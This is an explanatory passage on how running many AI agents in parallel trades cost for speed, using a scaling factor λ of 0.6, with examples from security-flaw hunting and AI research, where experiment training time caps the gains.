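At a λ of 0.6, a hundred agents do in one day what would take one agent 16 days, at six times the cost. For most purposes the extra speed is only a convenience, but it matters more when there is a deadline. If attackers are likely to find a security flaw within a week, a defender with a hundred agents will probably find it in time, while a defender with one will probably be too late, even though each agent is equally good at finding flaws.

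A job that would take one agent two years is practical only for a team, because a better model would come out long before the agent finished. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5.5 four months later, in September. At a λ of 0.6, a hundred agents would finish the same job in about six and a half weeks.

Speed matters most in AI research. Understanding AI points out that running experiments does not make a swarm's members smarter, but it may make the next model smarter. A swarm that finds the same improvements in half the time could make that model available sooner, and the new model might solve problems that no number of the old agents could. How much time this saves depends on the steps that agents cannot shorten. If an experiment involves training a model for three weeks, a thousand agents can prepare and analyse it very quickly, but they will still wait three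 weeks for the result.
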